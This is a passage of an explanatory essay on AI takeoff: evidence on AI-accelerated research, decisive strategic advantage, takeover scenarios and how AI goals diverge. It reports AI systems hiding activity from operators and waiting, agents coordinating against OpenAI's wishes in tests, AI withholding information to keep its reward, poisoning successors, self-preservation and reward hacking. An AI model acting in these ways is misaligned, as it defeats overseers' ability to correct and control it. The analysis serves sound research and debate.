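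Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The staff were also describing their own work with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and labour is only part of research effort. All this suggests that the true gain is below 9% per point, but an average over 16 points may not show a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

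The result also depends on the returns to research. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would put the returns at about 2.1 and the threshold at about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But tenfold growth fits poorly with their other numbers. Combined with training compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year, it would imply a gain of about 25 index points a year. Anthropic's models were gaining about 15.5 a year until early 2026, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on Mythos Preview.

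A report from OpenAI points the other way. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency gains have not sped up to match, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. Outsiders cannot check this because AI companies do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

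In a note for METR, two of its members call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Chan and colleagues cite the note as evidence for their view that AI is nearing the threshold, so they do not provide a second measurement.

### What the companies report

Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The last row comes from a later Anthropic publication that Chan and colleagues cite.

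| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code added per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speedup Claude achieves on a small training program | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
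| How often Claude picks a better next step than the researcher did | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of research and development work Claude completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The 52-fold speedup is far larger than the fourfold speedup that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve. But its size depends on how inefficient the starting program is, and Anthropic warns against interpreting it as a speedup of real training.

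The comparison of next steps favours Claude, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In a separate set where the researcher's choice was already good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the next steps in both sets, and also judged whether coding sessions had succeeded.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

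OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

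Agents at OpenAI still need a lot of human help. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produce is high-level planning. Researchers are running more experiments than before, but they also have more compute, so the agents cannot account for the whole increase. OpenAI believes agents are speeding up its research, though probably by less than these measures suggest.

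### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Writing code is only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time and agents made it eight times as fast, a project would take 56% as long, a speedup of 1.8. Faster coding can also create a backlog in other work. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much of it.

Some of the extra code also has little value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. This was useful work that people would probably have left undone, and the engineer in charge thought it would have taken a person four years.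 Counting it as four years of progress in AI research would greatly overstate its effect on the next model.

The fourfold gain in the calibration comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster. However, it has estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress through higher staff productivity would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed.

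Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that last estimate. Its guess is that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and it interprets the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring them to work about eight times as fast. If five is right and Anthropic's researchers really were working four times as fast, the company's progress should already have nearly doubled in speed. Either the poll greatly overstates the gain, or an acceleration should be visible in Anthropic's AI models.

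### Whether progress has kept accelerating

METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete, known as time horizons, provide evidence from outside the AI companies. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It says that horizons now double roughly every four months, whereas they used to double every seven. But its three examples imply about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. They show that growth was very fast but did not keep accelerating, though three models from one company are thin evidence.

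METR's test also has few tasks left that are hard enough for the newest models. METR could say only that Mythos Preview can handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of what the test can measure. A model that could handle 30-hour tasks might now get a similar result to one that could handle 300-hour tasks. This makes an acceleration hard to detect just as the companies report their largest gains.

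According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's horizons began growing 40% faster that October. These changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. A better training method could cause one such increase without AI systems doing any of the research, whereas a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI should keep raising the growth rate.

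Anthropic's models then followed a nearly straight line on the index until Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates of the new pace. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed with Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but this estimate depends heavily on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The jump may also be temporary, because leaked information suggests that Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of models than Opus, and a company can produce such a jump by using more compute.

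The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the jump was as large as it looked. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, he used Claude to convert Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. If he is right, progress sped up in 2024 but has not clearly kept accelerating since. The article reports the conversion without having verified it, and notes that one older model's score did not match the public figure. It does agree that Anthropic's internal tests might make its models look better than they are.

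### Easy gains and hard ones

AI could also speed up research in bursts that soon run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

q·e^(−hX − aZ) + (1 − q)·e^(−hX)

where q is the share that the robot can reach, X and Z are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. Both can pick the low apples, but only people can pick the high ones.

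Suppose there are 100 improvements to find, and AI agents are capable of finding 60 of them. Each month, people find 10% of all the improvements that remain, while agents on the same budget find half of those that remain among the 60.

| Improvements still to find | After 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 70 | 48 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| People alone | 90 | 73 | 53 | 39 | 28 |

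The agents make faster progress at first but then stall, and people overtake them in the ninth month. A company would do best to use agents first and people afterwards. Once people take over, they still find 10% of what remains each month, so the agents have given the company a head start without making its researchers any faster. Better agents can get further before they stall, which produces another jump in progress. Most models of the loop instead predict a lasting increase in the pace of research.

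Cunningham and Shetty draw on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training algorithm designed by people, cut the time by 21%, while two changes contributed by AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because its contributions came after people had already made large gains. In another project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes over two days, and it found 20 that together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking.

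These examples date from April 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved since. The model also omits the help agents give human researchers and the new easy gains that human discoveries open up. Even within the model, the loop can sustain itself if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. This requires enough improvements that are only slightly too hard for the current agents.

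Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration could stay narrow. AI might keep getting better at tasks with quick, clear tests of success, such as making algorithms efficient, but improve more slowly at work that is harder to check. AI could also run out of ways to make one kind of improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, no matter how good the AI that rewrites it is.

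### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former staff of leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 described a similar path from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves. They disagreed about what would come next, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

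The sample probably overstates how widely AI researchers share these concerns. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and recommendations. The split between companies and universities is also hard to interpret. Company researchers can see results that outsiders cannot, but they may also be more inclined to believe in the technology they have chosen to build.

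Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for themselves, mainly to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce compute for research. Four expected a public release. If companies hold back their best systems, tests of public models will understate what the best systems can do.

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its successor without human help. Chan and colleagues tentatively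 extrapolate that AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Clark's figure is several times higher than the METR study's, but the two are compatible. An AI system could design and train its successor without human help and still have to wait for the same chips, experiments and training runs as a human team. The METR forecasters also answered before most of the gains that the companies reported in 2026, and Clark helps run one of the companies trying to build such a system.

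## Whether a fast takeoff gives one project a decisive lead

If AI research speeds up, a company that starts a few months ahead of its rivals could end up with far more capable systems than theirs. Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of the world against all opposition. A forcible transition would be much easier for a company with that lead than for one whose rivals had comparable systems.

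### How a few months become a large gap

If ability doubles at regular intervals, the leader is ahead of a follower by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time)

With a doubling every six months, a four-month lead gives 2^(4/6), or about 1.6. With a doubling every month, it gives 2⁴, or 16.

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
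| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

If the follower repeats each of the leader's steps exactly four months later, the leader is ahead by the factor it grew over the last four months. That factor rises when growth accelerates, even though the lag stays the same, and shrinks when growth slows. If a software explosion carries the leader to the limits of what its chips can do, the follower reaches the same limits four months later, so the leader has only that long to turn its advantage into something permanent.

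A company that gets 16 times as much work out of each AI chip as its competitors do may still do less AI work than all of them together. If it owns 5% of the world's AI chips, it does about 46% of the world's AI work. With a factor of 1.6 it would do about 8%, and it would need a factor above 19 to do more than the rest of the world combined.

### What closes a lead and what widens it

Rivals can catch up without repeating all of the leader's work. They can read its papers, hire its staff, steal its models, or train their own models on its models' outputs, a technique called distillation. If the leader sells access to its best system, rivals can also use that system in their own research. AI companies depend on the same few chip manufacturers, so most hardware improvements reach all of them at about the same time.

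Secrecy blocks several of these routes. If a company keeps its best system for internal use, rivals can't rent or distil it. Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to do this. But a company that does so also gives up revenue it could have spent on chips.

More compute and more reinvestment widen a lead by making the leader grow faster. If the leader's ability doubles every five months and the follower's every six, the leader completes 12 doublings in five years and the follower 10, so the ratio of their abilities quadruples.

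### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where progress comes from

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people would improve many technologies, and each invention would make others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and then the railway. A single innovation is usually tiny compared with the world economy, so on this view no inventor gets far ahead of everyone else.

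Yudkowsky expects a few deep insights to matter far more than the rest. His main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution made only modest changes to the brain of a chimp-like ancestor and selected the result for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet that brain was general enough to design nuclear power stations. He concludes that small changes to a mind can have enormous effects. In his exchange with Christiano, he also argued that a developer could enlarge a working AI 100-fold by using 100 times as many chips, and that the enlarged system might have more brainpower than its designers.

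Hanson later listed what such an explosion, or "foom", would require. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes the list. One small venture would have to produce a system that explodes in power, and six things would have to be true:

- the venture finds a single, extremely potent innovation;
- it stops others from using that innovation during the explosion;
- its system becomes far better than people and other systems in most important areas;
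- the system can coordinate its own enormous operations;
- the system pursues plans of its own instead of serving as a tool;
- it turns against its owners' aims without their noticing in time to stop it.

An event that requires many conditions can be very unlikely. If each of the six conditions has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all six is 1.6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 53%. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* in effect defends the higher figures by arguing that superintelligence alone would satisfy most of the conditions. A superintelligent system could coordinate itself easily and would not need to share its innovation, because it could build a productive economy of its own.

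A commenter on the post, apparently Hanson himself, replied that the system becomes that intelligent only after the explosion, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good objection, but owners can miss early growth for more ordinary reasons. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies have no reliable measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run once a model acquired them.

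Hanson also expects the next economic transition to last about a decade, which he thinks would give developers plenty of time to find problems by ordinary testing. He bases the figure on earlier transitions, but there have been too few to rule out a much faster one.

Hanson also worried about a decisive lead held by well-meaning people. In a 2012 comment on an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he noted that their plan for safe AI would work only if every team building AI chose good values or the first successful team stopped all the others. He was wary of the concentration of power that even attempting this would require.

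### Christiano and Yudkowsky on weaker systems

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gave a different argument for gradual progress. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. That version would already transform the economy and give its owners great military power. The most powerful systems would therefore emerge in a world that weaker AI had already changed, and Christiano's growth test is meant to detect that change.

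He applied the same reasoning to investment. If a project can raise a certain sum to build AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to build AI that only transformed it, and collected the profits. Rivals could also use a slightly weaker system to gain a large military advantage and seize the leading project's assets before that project finished.

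Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the impact. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He expected regulation to hold back weaker AI, but not to stop an AI powerful enough to seize control.

His example of a threshold is a nuclear reactor, where a tiny difference in design determines whether the reaction grows. It dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions and grows if each causes 1.001. But growth past the threshold isn't necessarily fast. At 1.001, the reaction takes about 700 generations to double. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second, while a generation of AI models takes months. At three months per generation, doubling at the same growth factor would take more than 170 years.

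Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving AI about as fast as they were, which would mean its ability was doubling in around a year. The next doublings might take six months and then three. He argued that Yudkowsky had to explain why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in seconds. Christiano did allow for a sudden takeoff in one case. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and later began using it, the delayed gains could arrive all at once.

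Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution had not selected for animals useful for building power stations. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he argued that they should find general abilities as soon as those abilities are worth having. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and engineering does not show that engineering progress will be smooth. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. It also notes that Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

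They also disagreed about competition. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a sharp break from earlier progress. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and argued that large gains are easier in a field where few people have spent much money. He expected that by the time AI could transform the world, any project would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars in research.

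### Which expectations have held up

Large language models are evidence against Hanson's belief that progress would stay specific to each field. In 2021 Yudkowsky cited GPT-3 as a refutation of that belief, because the model could handle many kinds of text problem without separate training for each. Later models can handle even more. But progress in these models has depended on steady increases in chips, data and research effort, and no single insight has given one company a permanent lead. Both facts fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

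Christiano's 2021 predictions about coding have held up well. He predicted that poor coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones, and that these tools would speed up programming a great deal before any takeover. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and METR has found that the length of tasks models can handle has grown over several years.

He also expected very large investment, a steep expansion of chip manufacturing and probably trillions of dollars in AI revenue, a picture that Yudkowsky said his own model practically ruled out. Some of the investment has arrived. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud-computing companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The revenue is still far short of trillions. Even Anthropic, one of the most successful AI companies, was earning at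 a rate of only about $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

None of this tests their central disagreement. Christiano expects world output to double within a four-year period before the most powerful systems arrive, while Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until then. Output has not yet doubled that fast, which fits both views. Still, the evidence so far modestly favours Christiano, because his view requires weaker AI to become steadily more valuable, while Yudkowsky's only allows for it.

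The best current evidence on how quickly followers catch up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Its previous estimate was three months and about 7 points.

Other measurements broadly agree, though the lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

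Four months is a modest lead at today's pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 index points, so a gap of 8 points corresponds to roughly a 3.4-fold gain in efficiency. The gaps between the largest American companies are smaller. The best models that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each released between February and April 2026 score between 155 and 159.4 in Epoch AI's table, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

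These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and Yudkowsky expected research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. The lag could also become much more dangerous even if it stayed at four months. If ability doubled every month, the leader would have 16 times the ability of a follower four months behind.

### Takeover without a single leader

A gradual takeoff can still end with one project in control, as *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues. This could happen if world output took four years to double, satisfying Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, and AI progress then accelerated to monthly doublings, turning a small lead into a large one.

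AI systems could also take control without any one of them pulling ahead. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares takeoff in Davidson's compute-centric model to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. In the model, significantly superhuman systems follow within a year of AI that can do every job. Alexander later wrote takeover scenarios set in that world, in which many similar systems act together. There, AI systems as a group have the decisive lead over people, who may depend on them for most work, including much of the monitoring of other AI systems.

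A change in AI behaviour could look sudden even if ability grew smoothly. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to hide 95% of its activity would still expect its operators to catch it, so it would behave well and wait. A slightly better system that could hide everything would not have that reason to wait. If many systems reached that point at about the same time, their operators would have had little warning after years of good behaviour.

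Hanson expects the occasional AI venture to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thinks people as a whole would do fine as long as there were many ventures and each was only a small part of the economy. His argument works if the failures are largely independent. Suppose there are 100 ventures and each has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. If the failures are independent, about ten ventures fail, and the chance that more than half do is practically zero. But if all 100 run copies of one model with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, there is a 10% chance that they all fail.

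Real systems would fall somewhere in between. The agents that coordinated against OpenAI's wishes in its cybersecurity tests all belonged to one company, and systems from rival companies might expose one another instead of cooperating. But distillation, which helps followers catch up, can also make their models more like the leader's. The copying that prevents any one project from gaining a decisive lead could therefore make many systems more likely to fail in the same way.

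## How AI values could come to differ from human values

A flaw that many AI systems share is most dangerous when it affects what they try to do. Developers can cause such a flaw without meaning harm, either by leaving something important out of the goal they set or by setting the right goal and still ending up with a system that pursues a different one.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In reinforcement learning, developers use a reward function to score each of a system's actions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. Economists call a contract complete if it sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts almost never do. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the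 crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts also apply to reward functions. Nobody can think of every situation, and working out more terms takes time and money. Just as courts cannot verify some things that matter to the parties, developers do not know how to turn some things people value into a reward. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system circled a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

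A reward for something measurable can also make unmeasured work worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which encourages teachers to focus on test practice and neglect creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may work better, even though it gives teachers less incentive to raise scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might similarly need a weaker reward for speed, because its developers have no reliable way to reward courtesy to other drivers.

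Another remedy from economics is to sell the business to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of its decisions. The equivalent for an AI system that labels photographs on a social network would be a reward that also depends on revenue, the number of users and bad publicity. This would capture many harms that a score for correct labels alone misses, but a company's success is an incomplete measure of what is good for people.

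Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them in. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing her job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem, because breaking one might be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong even then if the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that AI systems need some way to consult law and custom, as the worker does.

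### What happens to the things nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world and always want more of each, but resources are limited, so they have to trade some attributes off against others. People give an AI system an objective that covers only J < L of these attributes, and the AI changes the world step by step to increase that objective as much as it can.

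A care home with 100 staff hours a day provides a simple example with two goods. It can spend the hours on medical checks, which it records, or on keeping residents company, which it does not. Suppose the value to residents is

√(hours of checks) + √(hours of company)

so that each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. An AI system plans the staff's time and gets a higher score for more hours of checks.

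| Hours of checks (the AI's score) | Hours of company | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 35 | 65 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The AI helps at first because the home was doing too few checks. By the fourth row, its score has quadrupled but residents are no better off than at the start, and in later rows they are worse off. The AI takes hours away from company only because it can use them for checks.

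Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every attribute omitted from the AI's objective ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the AI could trade some of it away for more of an attribute in its objective.

This is not always harmful. If the value to residents were the total number of hours, it would stay at 100 however the AI divided them. A second theorem gives the condition under which harm is certain. For any level of value, the achievable states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which here means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, people end up below any given level of value, whichever attributes they chose to measure and however the AI pursues them. In the care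 home, the loss stops at 10 because hours of company cannot fall below zero.

In another example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a website's recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system pursues only the first two and the others fall to zero, the total is about 14. In the paper's simulations, which start with high variety and well-being, the total eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers measure.

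People can avoid this outcome if they correct the objective in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revisions can guarantee improvement if the AI does not waste resources and does not change the world too much between revisions. If the care home's managers review the results each time the AI moves another 10 hours to checks, they can stop it at about 50 hours. If it moves 70 hours before the first review, it reaches 90 hours of checks, and the value to residents falls to 12.6, below where it started. In a fast takeoff, a flawed goal could therefore cause harm before people have a chance to correct it.

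The managers must also remain able to change the objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an advanced AI system that predicts people are about to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the old one.

### Unintended goals that fit the training data

AI systems can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which they earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. They could still avoid enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

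"Reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. Which one the system learns then depends on which is easier to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this kind of overlap between goals goal-environment ambiguity and shows formally that it can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal outside training.

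Success rates can hide the mistake. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The problem was easy to reduce in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate. Developers of a general AI system may not know what unintended goal it has learned, so they may not know which examples to add. In another experiment, agents that had to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still relied partly on the cheese's location after the researchers began to vary it within a small area.

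An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, which required keys, and made keys scarce during training. In tests where keys were plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who often care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible.

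*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were still standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. If the trees could not grow back from zero, it wiped them out permanently. The agent's growing ability had created a situation it had never met in training, even though nobody had changed its environment or its reward. A rapid takeoff could create such situations on a much larger scale.

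Shah and colleagues found a harmless example in the language model Gopher. They showed it ten arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

Companies train today's AI systems in several stages, so goals from one stage could affect the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They trained 96 of these agents in a second stage with its own target object. They then let every agent choose between two objects in 276 new combinations.

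The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that they had not been trained to choose between new objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which object in a pair an agent would choose more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs they had held back. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first target, even when those features no longer earned a reward. When the two targets shared a feature, agents learned to value the second target's other feature less, so reversing the order of the stages could change their final preferences.

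These were small networks in simple mazes, and large language models may behave differently. But if the result carries over, a final round of training in good behaviour may not remove a bad goal that a model learned earlier. Good values from early training might likewise survive later training on narrow tasks.

### Errors that pass to the next generation

Chan and colleagues warn that as AI systems take over AI research, misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. A system could do this deliberately, to preserve its own goals, or by accident. For example, if an AI that grades answers slightly prefers confident ones to correct ones, a successor that learns from its grades will probably become overconfident. People would also have fewer chances to notice such problems, and Chan and colleagues expect people to lose some of the expertise needed to find and fix them.

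The risk builds up more slowly if AI systems get better at catching flaws as they get better at research. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of introducing a serious flaw that all later ones inherit. The chance of getting through ten generations without one is then about 35%. If the chance of a new flaw instead starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the chance of never introducing one is about 81%. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up safety research as well as progress in capabilities, but nobody knows which would improve faster. Competition could also favour some flawed systems over better ones, through a kind of evolutionary selection.

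### Intelligence, goals and resources

Even a very intelligent system might not recognise its mistakes and adopt better goals, because intelligence helps a system achieve its goal but does not by itself provide a reason to change it. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a common argument for this, Bostrom's principle that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. For example, if programmers reversed the scoring in a chess program, it would become just as good at finding moves that lose.

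Bostrom's principle implies that developers cannot assume greater AI ability will correct the errors that they or their AI systems have made. It concerns what is possible, so it does not show that training usually produces bad goals.

AI systems with very different final goals can also have similar intermediate goals. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists self-preservation, resource acquisition, efficiency and better technology as intermediate goals of this kind. A system that wants to prove as many theorems as possible would benefit from more chips and electricity, and so would one that wants to cure as many diseases as possible. Both would also have a reason to avoid being switched off or having their goals changed, because they would then prove fewer theorems or cure fewer diseases.

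The argument that AI systems would seek resources is much stronger for open-ended goals than for limited ones. A system that has to prove one particular theorem has little use for another data centre once it has succeeded. For insatiable goals, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources keeps rising relative to the value people would get. Suppose one AI can prove 10 theorems with a given amount of electricity, and its successor can prove 1,000. If both simply want more theorems, the successor loses 100 times as much by giving up that electricity. Mohseni acknowledges that the usual argument for resource-seeking supports only part of this assumption.

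Whether an AI that wants resources would use force to get them depends on what it could gain by fighting. The desire for resources could come from training instead of deliberate planning. The agents that collected useless keys had learned to seek keys when keys were scarce and useful, and had not worked out that keys would help them achieve some larger aim.

### Learning values from human text

Language models seem to weaken the argument from incomplete contracts, because developers no longer have to write down everything that matters. The models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) describes how this persuaded many researchers that models could learn an approximation of shared human norms given enough data. A classic example of the older worry is an AI that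 is told to make dinner, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. A modern language model has been trained on enough text to predict that this would horrify the family.

The robot in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 example of the vase had no access to the customs that guide a human worker, but a language model has read a great deal about them. This makes a model less likely to do something terrible simply because nobody thought to forbid it.

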